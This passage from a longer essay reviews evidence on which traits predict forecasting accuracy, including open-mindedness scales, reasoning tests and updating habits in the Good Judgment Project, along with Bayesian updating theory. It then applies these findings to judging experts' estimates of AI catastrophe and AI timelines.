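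Part of AOT's small correlation may come from other traits, since open-minded forecasters were also slightly more intelligent and knew slightly more about politics. When the researchers put AOT into a regression with intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork, it was no longer significant. They then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several connected relationships at once, and added updating and the time people spent on a question before forecasting. In that model AOT had a direct effect of .07 (confidence interval .01 to .13), meaning that a forecaster one standard deviation higher in AOT was .07 standard deviations more accurate, other things being equal. The direct effect of intelligence was .24. An effect as small as AOT's can easily be significant in one analysis and not in another, so the two results hardly conflict.

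The tournament data offer little support for the laboratory explanation that open-minded people forecast better because they search longer. If that were right, they should have spent more time on each question or returned to it more often. AOT correlated at only .05 with each of these measures, though it had been strongly linked to effort in the online studies. Time on a page is a crude measure of research, however, since forecasters could read the news elsewhere.

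Even intelligence predicted accuracy less well as the tournament went on. Scores on the pattern test correlated with accuracy at .22 for the first 50 questions and .10 for the last 50. Mellers and colleagues suggest that practice partly makes up for differences in ability, at least among fairly able people.

A larger reanalysis also found little benefit from thinking styles. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) examined 29 variables across all four years of the tournament, with 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. Apart from the size of people's updates and membership of a superforecaster team, every significant coefficient lay between −.06 and .05. This looks even worse for AOT than the earlier result, in large part because Schuler and colleagues predicted scores on single questions, which depend far more on luck than an average over a hundred questions does.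 A rough calculation from the reliability of the averages suggests that a correlation of .10 with a forecaster's average score would shrink to .02 or .03 on a single question.

More troubling, their results depend on the scoring rule. The ordinary Brier score, as they calculate it, covers only the days after someone's first forecast, so people can improve their scores by waiting until the answer is clearer. They compared it with scores that take timing into account, and their preferred version counts errors more heavily as a question nears its end. The results for AOT and the fox–hedgehog measure changed under these alternatives. So did the results for training and ordinary teams, whose benefits disappeared, so this sensitivity isn't limited to thinking styles. But when a marker starts at only .10, even a small drop would remove much of its predictive value.

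### Noisy answers and similar people

There are two reasonable excuses for AOT's poor showing. The questionnaire may be too noisy, and the forecasters may have been too alike.

Noise weakens a correlation because some of the variation in scores has nothing to do with the trait. Psychologists estimate a scale's reliability from how well the answers to its items agree, on a scale where 1 means no noise. The AOT questionnaire had a reliability of .65, which is mediocre, and the forecasters' accuracy scores had .88. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

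.10 / √(.65 × .88) ≈ .13

So if the researchers had measured both open-mindedness and forecasting skill perfectly, the correlation would have been about .13, and the more open-minded of two forecasters would have been more accurate 54% of the time. The same correction raises the correlation for the pattern test, which had a reliability of .71, from .23 to .29. Measurement noise therefore can't explain why AOT predicted accuracy less well than intelligence did.

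A novice also can't use the corrected figure, because she sees only a noisy score. A more reliable questionnaire would help her slightly. Stanovich and Toplak recommend a new 13-item AOT scale and estimate its reliability at .84. If it measures the same trait, using it in the tournament would have raised the observed correlation from .10 to about .11.

The second excuse is stronger. The average AOT score was 5.91 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and nobody scored below 4, the neutral point. People who volunteer for two years of forecasting, with constant feedback on their mistakes, probably like the idea of changing their minds. When nearly everyone in a group is open-minded, which statisticians would call restriction of range, open-mindedness can't do much to separate good forecasters from bad ones, just as height hardly predicts success among professional basketball players.

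If r is the correlation in the narrow group and the wider population varies u times as much on the trait, the correlation in the wider population should be

ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

This assumes that the relationship is linear and that the variation in accuracy not explained by the trait is the same in both groups. If the spread of AOT scores were one and a half times as wide in the general public as among the forecasters, the correlation would rise from .10 to .15, and if it were twice as wide, to .20. With the noise-corrected correlation of .13, doubling the spread of true open-mindedness would give about .26.

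Those multiples are guesses, but other data suggest that the tournament sample was unusual. In the first study by Haran and colleagues, AOT correlated at .30 with a three-item test of overriding tempting wrong answers, compared with .08 among the tournament's forecasters. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to actively open-minded thinking?*, also found a correlation of .43 between AOT and intelligence among 670 people. Among Haran's ordinary online participants, AOT correlated at about .2 with accuracy when they could gather useful information. This is roughly what the correction would predict, although their tasks were very different from the tournament's.

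So AOT may well predict accuracy better in the general public than in the tournament. That doesn't help the novice much, because she is choosing between AI researchers, forecasters and other people who think about evidence for a living. Most of them would presumably agree that people should consider evidence against their beliefs, so the spread of their scores is probably closer to that of the narrow tournament sample than to that of the public.

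Mellers and colleagues also left the superforecasters out of their main analysis, because the project had put them in special teams. Leaving out the best forecasters could have hidden a link between AOT and exceptional skill, but the results were the same with them included.

### Tests of reasoning

Tests that make people think may predict accuracy better than questionnaires about thinking. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed more than 40 measures for identifying skilled forecasters and sorted them into five classes, roughly from strongest to weakest. Thinking styles and intelligence are both in the fourth class, behind past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, and behaviour on the forecasting site. Of the two, intelligence has the better record. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, for instance, found that it consistently predicted accuracy.

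More recent tests predict accuracy much better than the ones used in the tournament. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, gave 170 people about 100 minutes of reasoning tests and 15 forecasting questions. For each question, participants gave a range of estimates for the value of an economic, political or entertainment figure on a future date. Overall test scores correlated with accuracy at .71. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was .67. At that level, the higher scorer of two people would be the more accurate forecaster about 73% of the time.

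One of the most useful tests measured denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 in 100 as more likely than 1 in 10 because 9 is the bigger number. Another asked people to revise a probability given new information. Merkle and colleagues also worked out how to shorten the testing. Everyone starts with the test that is most informative about an average person, and after each test a computer estimates the person's ability and uses that estimate to pick the next one. A fixed set of tests that took 17 minutes still correlated with accuracy at .61.

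The .67 isn't directly comparable with AOT's .10, because it was obtained under more favourable conditions. Merkle and colleagues recruited their first sample on Facebook, so it probably included many more weak reasoners than a tournament for graduates. Forecasting where a line on a graph will go next is also more like the tests themselves than forecasting a coup is. The battery contained no AOT questionnaire, so we can't tell from these data how well AOT would have predicted accuracy under the same conditions, or whether it would have added anything to the test scores.

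The same research programme produced *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with some real forecasting questions and explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on other questions. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for more traditional measures of intelligence. Good forecasting therefore depends partly on a kind of reasoning about probability that general intelligence tests don't fully measure.

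The 75% depends partly on the forecasting questions, which directly measure how well someone forecasts. A former Good Judgment Project forecaster reports in the newsletter *Telling the Future* that in an earlier version, also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the reasoning tasks alone explained about 40% of the variance and the full test more than 60%. The test was also better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. Merkle and colleagues also found that most of their tests gave more information about people of below-average ability.

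This limits how much such tests could help the novice, even if prominent AI experts agreed to take them. Most AI researchers would presumably pass a test of whether 9 in 100 is less than 1 in 10. The tests could rule out someone who can't reason about probability, but they would be less useful for choosing between two capable people who put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and 40%.

### Criticism of the scale

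AOT questionnaires have a modest record in forecasting, but they do measure something, since they predict other kinds of good reasoning. Stanovich and Toplak compared a 30-item version with 20 tests of rational thinking, on topics such as probability and overconfidence. Scores correlated with all 20 tests, and for 17 of them they improved on predictions from cognitive ability alone. People with high scores are also less likely to believe in superstitions and conspiracy theories.

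But Stanovich and Toplak, who wrote many of the items in earlier versions, now think that some of them are unfair to religious people because they use the word "belief". Asked whether people should revise their beliefs when the evidence changes, a secular respondent may think of something trivial, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter, while a religious respondent may think of her faith. The two may then answer differently even if they are equally willing to change their minds about trivial things. Stanovich and Toplak admit that they didn't notice this when they wrote the items, perhaps because they were secular themselves.

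When another research team replaced "belief" with "opinion" in the questionnaire, the correlation between AOT and religious belief fell from −.42 to −.20. Four of the seven items in the version used by the Good Judgment Project contain the word "beliefs", so a religious forecaster could have scored lower for reasons unrelated to how she forecasts. That would weaken the link between AOT and accuracy. The new 13-item scale mostly uses "opinion" or "something I think" instead.

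Liberals tend to score higher on AOT. *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that found AOT and liberal ideology to be different traits, and AOT to be the better predictor of sound reasoning. This suggests that AOT isn't just another name for liberal politics, but it doesn't show that every item is politically neutral, and a novice who used AOT scores to choose experts would still tend to favour liberal ones.

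The most serious criticism of AOT scales is that scores repeatedly fail to predict who avoids myside bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in favour of what one already wants to believe. Avoiding this bias is the core of Baron's idea. In one study, Toplak and Stanovich asked people to list arguments on several public issues. Participants listed more arguments for their own side, and those with high AOT scores were just as one-sided as the rest. Other researchers found similar results when they asked people to judge how strong arguments were. Conservatives score lower than liberals on AOT scales, but they don't show more myside bias.

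One study found that liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores. A later study didn't replicate that, but it also found no sign that high scorers disagreed less than low scorers.

Stanovich and Toplak think the explanation is the difference between ordinary beliefs and convictions. People can easily give up the belief that roses are red if shown that the local roses are brown. Convictions, which are tied to people's values and their sense of who they are, are much harder to set aside. Baron similarly thinks that people may sincerely endorse open-minded standards and follow them most of the time, but make exceptions where they are strongly committed to a view. Myside bias may not even be a general trait, because people who show a lot of it on one issue don't tend to show it on others. It depends more on how strongly someone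 holds the particular belief.

This could help explain why AOT predicts some accuracy in tournaments, where few forecasters have an identity tied to questions such as Greece's credit rating. It also makes AOT less useful for judging experts on AI catastrophe. Many of the experts a novice would compare have spent years defending a position in public, and some chose their careers because of it. Their views are likely to be convictions, so a high AOT score would be least informative about the opinion the novice wants to assess.

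Stanovich and Toplak conclude that to find out how someone treats evidence on a contested issue, researchers have to show her evidence against a specific belief she holds and see how she responds.

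## Records of updating: frequent, small changes of estimate

Forecasting tournaments offer a rough version of that test, because they record whether people change their estimates as news comes in. Mellers and colleagues found that the number of forecasts people made per question correlated with accuracy at .49, the highest correlation they found for any trait, condition or behaviour. People averaged only 1.58 forecasts per question, so they often made one estimate and never returned to it.

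Frequent updating predicted accuracy beyond what intelligence or hard work could explain. It remained the strongest predictor when the researchers controlled for intelligence, political knowledge, AOT, training, teamwork and the time people spent on a question before forecasting. The number of questions people attempted, another sign of effort, had no significant relationship with accuracy. Intelligent people, knowledgeable people and team members all tended to update more often, which accounted for part of their advantage in accuracy.

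But frequent updaters didn't start with better estimates than other people. When Mellers and colleagues fitted their model only to each person's first forecast on a question, the advantage of frequent updaters disappeared, and it grew when they used only last forecasts.

### How the scoring rewards frequent updates

Part of that improvement comes from the tournament's daily scoring, because someone who never returned to a question was still scored on an estimate that might be months old.

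*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a blog post about the forecasting site Metaculus, gives an example of how much updating can affect a forecaster's score. Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day, and the question is whether a 0 will come up within ten days. The chance is 65% at the start, but if no 0 has appeared by the last day, it has fallen to 10%. Suppose two forecasters know equally much about dice, but the first says 65% and leaves it there, while the second recalculates before each roll. If no 0 comes up, the first averages a Brier score of 0.85 on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, and the second averages 0.40. The second does worse if a 0 comes up late, but still averages 0.40 across all possible outcomes, compared with 0.45 for the first.

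Atanasov and colleagues analysed all four years of the project and found that timing mattered and the status quo held in 73% of the tournament questions they studied. A typical question asked whether a leader would lose power by a certain date, and the leader stayed in power. Forecasters could improve their scores on such questions just by lowering their estimates of the probability of change as the deadline approached.

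The researchers controlled for how far through a question's life each forecast came. Forecasts made at the end scored 0.73 standard deviations better than those made at the beginning. At the same point in a question's life, the more frequent half of updaters scored only 0.11 standard deviations better than the other half, or 0.08 after the researchers also controlled for the size of updates. However, frequent updaters kept most of their lead on the other 27% of questions, so they must have done more than adjust their estimates as time passed.

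Later work treats the timing of forecasts as a serious problem for measuring skill. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* used data from a later tournament to estimate each person's skill while accounting for how long before the outcome they made each forecast, and these estimates identified skilled forecasters better than simpler scores did. When Atanasov and Himmelstein calculated skill in a similar way for the Good Judgment Project, their estimates correlated at only .30 with the usual accuracy scores. Timing doesn't fully explain this low correlation, because the method also works less well when people answer only some of the questions.

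For a novice comparing two researchers' views on AI catastrophe, the relevant advantage is the one frequent updaters have at a given moment, because both researchers are forecasting today and neither is close to a deadline that will make the question easier. Much of the .49 comes from updating as a deadline approaches, so that part can't help her choose between them.

### Frequency, size and confirmation

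Atanasov and colleagues explained in Scientific American that identifying a superforecaster took at least nine months of forecasts, so they looked for earlier clues. They studied 515 people who worked alone and had updated their forecasts on at least ten questions. Together these people covered 481 questions.

Besides update frequency and update size, they measured confirmation rate, the share of a forecaster's entries that repeated her previous number. In the earlier example about Bashar al-Assad, one of the forecaster's four entries was a confirmation, so her rate was 25%.

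The researchers randomly split each forecaster's questions into two halves, measured her updating on one half and used it to predict her accuracy on the other. They repeated this with 50 different splits. If they had measured updating and accuracy on the same questions, bad luck could have created a correlation, because a forecaster surprised by events has to make a large change and also gets a bad score, even if her original estimate was reasonable.

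| Measure | Average forecaster | Correlation between the two halves | Correlation with accuracy on the other half | Chance of picking the better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent updates | 2.0 forecasts per question | .98 | .32 | 60% |
| Smaller updates | 20 points | .79 | .45 | 65% |
| Fewer confirmations | 19% of forecasts | .83 | .04 | 51% |

The last column uses the formula given earlier. People's updating habits were very stable, especially how often they updated. They were more stable than accuracy, which had a correlation of .75 between halves. Measuring update size and accuracy on the same questions raised their correlation only from .45 to .49, so bad luck explains very little of the relationship.

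The correlation for update frequency is lower than the .49 in the earlier paper, although both come from the same tournament. The earlier sample included people who worked in teams, and Atanasov and colleagues left out people who hardly ever updated. That exclusion narrows the range of frequencies, which would tend to weaken the correlation.

Updating often and updating in small steps matter about equally in raw scores. The researchers' model predicts a Brier score of 0.36 for an average, untrained forecaster. Her predicted score is 0.33 if she makes 2.8 forecasts per question and 0.39 if she makes 1.1. It is also 0.33 if she moves her estimate 10 points at a time and 0.39 if she moves it 31.

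Frequency and size correlated only weakly with each other (−.26), so they provide partly separate information. The researchers divided people into four groups, splitting them at 1.6 forecasts per question and at 19 points:

| Updates | Forecasters | Brier score (0 to 2) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
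| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

The best group scored 0.14 better than the worst, and about 0.12 of that came from discrimination. So people who made small, frequent updates were much better at telling which events would happen, not just cautious. Some of this advantage again reflects having fresher forecasts when questions were nearly over.

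Forecasters who more often confirmed their estimates by re-entering the same number were slightly less accurate, once the researchers controlled for the frequency and size of their updates. Without those controls, most of this effect was hidden, because people who confirmed often also tended to change their numbers often (a correlation of .51), and frequent updating went with better accuracy. Re-entering a number takes effort, so these forecasters were paying attention to the question, but they may have concluded too readily that the news changed nothing. The link was no longer significant when the researchers also controlled for intelligence, political knowledge and AOT, so it is too fragile to be much use as a marker.

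Update size and frequency both still predicted accuracy in the same test. Size was the strongest predictor in that model, ahead of intelligence, while AOT had no significant relationship with accuracy. People don't seem to expect this. When Atanasov asked 30 Twitter users which of four measures best predicted accuracy, 40% chose open-mindedness and fewer than 20% chose update size, the correct answer.

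When the researchers controlled for past accuracy, larger updates still went with slightly worse accuracy (a coefficient of .024 in their table). The article's text prints the coefficient with a minus sign, which must be a misprint, because 97% of the repeated splits gave a positive coefficient.

### Small updates are a sign of a good first estimate

Frequent updaters and small updaters were accurate for different reasons, which shows up when their first and last forecasts are scored separately:

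| Difference between forecasters | Gain on first forecasts | Gain on last forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more frequent | None | 0.18 |
| Updates one standard deviation smaller | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The gains are measured in standardised Brier scores. Frequent updaters also logged in more often, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on AOT, but they didn't score higher on the researchers' intelligence tests. They seem to have done better by taking in more information.

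By contrast, forecasters who made small updates read no more news than those who made large ones, and they didn't score higher on actively open-minded thinking (AOT). They were more intelligent, and more accurate from the start. During the last third of the time a question was open, small updates no longer predicted accuracy.

The natural explanation is that people who start close to the right answer need to move less. Suppose one forecaster starts at 15% and another at 60%, and both end at 5% on an event that doesn't happen. The first has moved 10 points and the second 55. The second forecaster's large update is evidence of a poor first estimate, but she was right to make it and would have done worse if she had moved only 10 points.

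Atanasov and colleagues tested this by simulating larger and smaller updates for everyone. In the Assad example, the forecaster went from 25% to 45% and then to 9%. If her updates had been 30% smaller, she would have gone to 39% and then to 14%. If they had been 30% larger, she would have gone to 51% and then to 4%. The researchers adjusted all the real forecasts in the same way and scored the last forecast each person would have made.

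Shrinking everyone's updates made Brier scores up to 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved scores, but only by 0.3% on average. About 65% of forecasters would have gained from larger updates and 25% from smaller ones. Even people who already made small updates would have gained slightly from making them larger. Choosing the right people mattered much more than adjusting their updates. Small updaters had an average Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for large updaters (lower is better).

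So it would be a mistake to advise people to make smaller updates, even though the people who did so were more accurate. Small updates aren't always a good sign either, because a stubborn forecaster also makes them, and her first estimate may be far off. The group that made small, infrequent updates scored 0.394, worse than the group that made large, frequent ones.

A novice who sees a researcher's estimate of AI catastrophe barely move over several years can't tell from the small changes alone whether he was about right to begin with or is ignoring evidence. In the tournament, people's habits across dozens of questions helped to separate these possibilities, but she can't separate them using a single question that has no outcome yet.

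Measuring updates in percentage points also favours people with very low estimates. A researcher who goes from 2% to 4% has doubled their estimate but moved only 2 points, while a colleague who goes from 40% to 30% has moved 10. The tournament results don't show that the first change is a better sign of accuracy.

### What training did

The project randomly assigned some forecasters to training, which provides evidence beyond comparisons of different kinds of people. The training improved accuracy by 8% to 10% in each season. Trained forecasters made updates that were 12% smaller, averaging 19 points instead of 22. They also updated about 15% more often, although that difference could have been due to chance (p = .075).

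The forecasters learned in training to start from base rates, though nobody told them to make small changes. Starting from base rates should produce a better first estimate and stop a forecaster from overreacting to a single vivid story.

Atanasov and colleagues then estimated how much of the benefit of training came through changes in updating. Smaller updates accounted for 29% of it, with a confidence interval from 9% to 55%. More frequent updates accounted for 17%, but the confidence interval for that estimate included zero. Confirmations accounted for essentially none.

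The researchers conclude that training led people to make smaller updates, which in turn made them more accurate. The effect of training on update size is well supported, because they assigned training at random, but the effect of update size on accuracy is not, because they didn't randomly assign anyone to make small updates. Training may instead have improved people's first estimates, which would make them more accurate and also leave them with less to correct. This explanation fits better with the simulation, in which smaller updates alone made forecasts worse.

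### Sudden change, elite forecasters and other data

Most of the tournament's questions concerned situations that changed gradually, if at all. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common. One event in a football match can sharply change the odds, and news about a drug trial arrives rarely but can be decisive. A forecaster who makes only small changes in these settings is probably ignoring important information. Atanasov and colleagues doubt that the gradual pace of most questions explains their findings, because the tournament also covered the Arab Spring and the Greek debt crisis.

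Their own data give more reason for doubt than they acknowledge. When they separately analysed the questions on which something changed or timing didn't matter, the coefficient for update size fell from .087 to .028 and was no longer significant, although the main text says that size was significant in every check. Only 165 people had answered enough of these questions, compared with 482 for the rest, so the estimate is less precise. Still, we would expect this drop if small updates partly reflect a tendency to bet on the status quo. An AI catastrophe would be an extreme departure from the status quo, and the evidence for this marker is weakest on questions where the status quo changed.

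Experts can also make small changes for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues cite a study in which experts adjusted companies' statistical sales forecasts. Small adjustments made the forecasts less accurate, while large ones made them more accurate. The experts may have made the small adjustments mainly to look attentive. Tournament forecasters had little reason to do this, but public experts on AI may, because they have an audience.

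Frequent updating also seems to have diminishing returns. Superforecasters made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question, with an average update of 11 points. Among 175 of them, those who made smaller updates were still more accurate, by about as much as in the main sample. Those who updated more often were not significantly more accurate overall, though the sample was small and the estimated association was about two thirds as large as for ordinary forecasters. A second forecast probably takes in important news, while a sixth may add little besides reactions to noise.

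A reanalysis by Atanasov and Himmelstein qualifies the result for update size. They used a model that drops predictors which add too little, and included the distance between each person's first forecast and the crowd's combined forecast at the time. This distance was the strongest predictor. With it included, update size added almost nothing in one half of the data and only a little in the other, while update frequency added a little in both. People who began far from the crowd tended to make larger updates, with a correlation of .66 between the two measures.

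Small updaters may therefore have looked good partly because they began near a consensus that was usually right. A record of small updates is useful for spotting talent in a tournament but less useful on AI catastrophe, where informed people disagree widely and the novice wants to know which of them is right. If a minority view turned out to be correct, people who already held it would need to update little, but people who adopted it later would have to make large changes.

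Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project. Every correlation between updating and accuracy in Atanasov and Himmelstein's review comes from that tournament. Karvetski and colleagues report higher average correlations, .52 for frequency and .57 for size, but they used the same tournament and a measure of accuracy that also depends on how many questions people answered. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) ranks updating among the best predictors that don't use past accuracy, but it cites Atanasov and Himmelstein for this, and its own data also come from the project.

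*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tests whether the site's combined forecasts keep drifting in the same direction after they move, which would suggest that the crowd reacts too slowly to news. It finds a little of this drift over one day and none over two, so the crowd as a whole is apparently not very slow. This result doesn't show whether the individuals who update most often, or in the smallest steps, are the ones to trust.

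## What probability theory says about good updating

Forecasters who made small updates in the tournament were more accurate, but shrinking everyone's updates would have made forecasts worse. The tournament results therefore don't tell a forecaster how far to move after a particular piece of news. Bayes' rule does, and it is easiest to use with odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and the rule is:

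new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a coup a 10% chance, then reads that the head of the army has cancelled a trip abroad. If he is twice as likely to cancel before a coup as at other times, her odds should go from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%. If she had instead read that tanks had surrounded the palace, and that was 81 times as likely with a coup coming, her odds should have gone to 81:9, or 90%, and moving only to 18% would have been a serious mistake.

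Weak evidence can also add up to a large change. Five independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise her probability from 10% to 18%, then 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%. The signs have to be independent because five newspapers repeating one rumour should count only once.

Percentage-point changes are also a poor measure of how seriously someone takes evidence. Under Bayes' rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves someone who starts at 2% to about 4%, and someone who starts at 40% to about 57%.

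Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*). A habit of making small updates would reduce the first error but worsen the second.

### How much movement to expect

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. It follows from splitting her probability for an event H according to whether some evidence E turns up:

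P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The right-hand side is the average of her two possible future estimates. If that average were higher than her current estimate, she would already have reason to raise her current estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks catastrophe is very likely, calls this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in a 2007 essay with that title.

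Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the martingale property to work out how much a rational person should change her mind in total. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's, and write E[ ] for an average over what might happen. Since E[q] = p, the expected movement is

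E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

At every step, the forecaster's expected movement equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty. Her uncertainty is zero once she learns the outcome, so her expected movement over the life of the question equals her initial uncertainty, p(1 − p).

For a forecaster who starts at 10%, that is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If she hears nothing until the outcome, she has a 90% chance of dropping 10 points (movement 0.01) and a 10% chance of rising 90 points (movement 0.81), which averages 0.09. Suppose instead that she first reads a report with a 20% chance of raising her estimate to 30% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 5%. On average, the report adds 0.01 to her movement and the outcome adds 0.08, so the total is still 0.09.

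This lets us test her updating without knowing what evidence she saw. If she starts at 10% on each of 100 unrelated questions, her movement should add up to about 9. A total of 18 would suggest that she moves too much, while a total far below 9 would suggest that she moves too little.

Augenblick and Rabin connect the test to four common biases. In their example, a forecaster starts at 20% and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, either for or against the event:

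| How she updates | Estimate after evidence for | Estimate after evidence against | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule | 50% | 6% | 20% |
| Overreacts to the evidence | 80% | 2% | 27% |
| Gives her earlier estimate too little weight | 67% | 11% | 29% |
| Underreacts to the evidence | 33% | 11% | 18% |
| Gives her earlier estimate too much weight | 20% | 2% | 7% |

The averages are weighted to reflect the 68% chance that the evidence points against the event. Only Bayes' rule keeps the average estimate at 20%. Overreacting to evidence or neglecting an earlier estimate pulls the average towards 50% and produces too much movement. The other two biases pull it towards certainty and produce too little movement.

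Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 Good Judgment Project forecasters and 291 questions and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. The tendency was fairly stable. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at .71 with excess movement in the second half. Random noise in reported forecasts also adds movement, but it would have to be implausibly large to explain the result, with a standard deviation of about 13 points for someone whose real estimate was 50%.

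A poor starting estimate can add to the excess even without any overreaction to news, as when someone starts at 90% for no good reason and then sensibly moves to 60%. That fits the tournament finding that large updates often corrected poor first estimates.

The test is nearly useless for one person on one question. For a forecaster who starts at 10%, Augenblick and Rabin can reject rational updating with 95% confidence only if her movement exceeds 1.64, about 18 times the expected amount. Going from 10% to 90% and back adds up to only 1.28. This cutoff is conservative. There is no cutoff for too little movement, because a rational person may have seen very little news.

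A forecaster who ignores evidence can also pass the test, however many questions she answers, because her estimates look like those of a rational person who never received the evidence. The forecaster above who stayed at 10% until the outcome is an example. The test therefore measures whether someone's changes of mind are consistent with one another, not whether she is well informed.

### Why rational estimates can drift

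The martingale property restricts the average change, but upward and downward moves don't have to be equally likely. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within ten years, with a constant risk of about 2.2% a year. After one quiet year, the chance that it will happen in the remaining nine is about 18%. So a rational forecaster has a 98% chance of lowering her estimate by 2 points and a 2% chance of raising it to 100%, and the average is still 20%.

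If nothing happens, she should keep lowering her estimate, to 11% after five years and 2% after nine. She has an 80% chance of lowering it every year for a decade. In that case, her total movement will be about 0.004, compared with the 0.16 she should have expected at the start. It would have been far larger if the event had happened.

Predictable drift can also occur without a deadline. A forecaster who is 80% sure that a candidate will win should expect most of the news to favour that candidate. She might have a 75% chance of going up to 85% and a 25% chance of falling to 65%, which still averages 80%. She can't raise her estimate in advance, because the less likely fall would be three times as large as the rise.

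### The dispute over AI forecasts

In April 2022, Metaculus's predicted date for an early form of general AI moved about five years closer. Yudkowsky responded that being a slightly better Bayesian means watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" years after making the same change yourself. He added that a sane person's beliefs should follow a random walk, and wondered what Metaculus forecasters would predict the site's forecast to be three years later. In May the date moved closer by a similar amount again.

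If he meant that rational estimates never drift predictably, he was wrong, because, as he explained in his own 2007 essay, a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low chance of strong evidence in the other. A more reasonable version of his complaint is that the forecasters already had the information they needed and were slow to use it.

In the LessWrong post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) objected that Yudkowsky was criticising people who put their forecasts on record while not recording his own. In the comments, Yudkowsky counted his April remark as a successful prediction that the date would move again. One commenter replied that most Metaculus forecasters would also have expected a five-year shift at some point in three years. The same commenter later pointed out that the median on a Metaculus question about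 general AI had gone from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September and then back to 2038, which is not a steady drift towards a foreseeable conclusion.

The commenters also disagreed about how surprising the news had been. The May change followed the release of Gato, a DeepMind system that could handle both language and games. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that forecasters should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined already published methods. David Johnston, a Metaculus forecaster, answered that he had doubted anyone would bother to build one system that did both. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. Its release could therefore be strong evidence to him but very weak evidence to someone who had never shared his doubt.

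The passage of time doesn't excuse the forecasters, because it should move the expected date of an invention later. If general AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is always ten years, so each year that passes without it moves the expected date one year later.

But an expected date can also rationally drift closer. Suppose someone thinks that general AI has a 70% chance of arriving in 10 years and a 30% chance of arriving in 60. The average is 25 years, and it will most likely fall towards 10 as evidence comes in.

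Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, would be likely under some process, unless we know how uncertain the person was. Metaculus also reports a median, and the martingale property applies only to averages. So nobody can show from the moving dates alone that the forecasters were irrational. Yudkowsky's complaint depends on whether they should have foreseen advances such as Gato, and a novice can't judge that technical question.

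### Predictable worry about AI catastrophe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more careful version of the complaint in a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk. He had noticed that people, himself included, became more worried each time a better model came out, even when they had expected it to be better. He thought his gut feelings hadn't kept up with what he already believed.

In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then still years away, will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her estimate today should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. If she says 10% now because the danger feels remote, she is ignoring something she already expects to learn.

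People should also think it unlikely that their estimate of a risk will ever rise to many times its current level. If someone thinks there is a chance c that her estimate will one day be x times as high, that possibility alone contributes c × x times her current estimate to the average of her possible future estimates. That average can't exceed her current estimate, so c can't be more than 1/x. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% should therefore think it at most 5% likely that he will ever reach 40%. A large fall from a moderate estimate needn't be rare. His colleague at 40% can rationally think it up to 61% likely that she will one day be at 2%, because her estimate of a safe outcome would only have to rise from 60% to 98%.

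Carlsmith accepts that sceptics can sometimes reasonably expect to become more worried. For example, you might be in a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of leading to a waterfall. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your overall risk is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after a mile will say so. You will probably see no sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%, though you will still probably survive. Someone who thinks that general AI is likely but probably safe should expect a similarly modest rise in worry as it approaches. A jump to 50% would need some other explanation.

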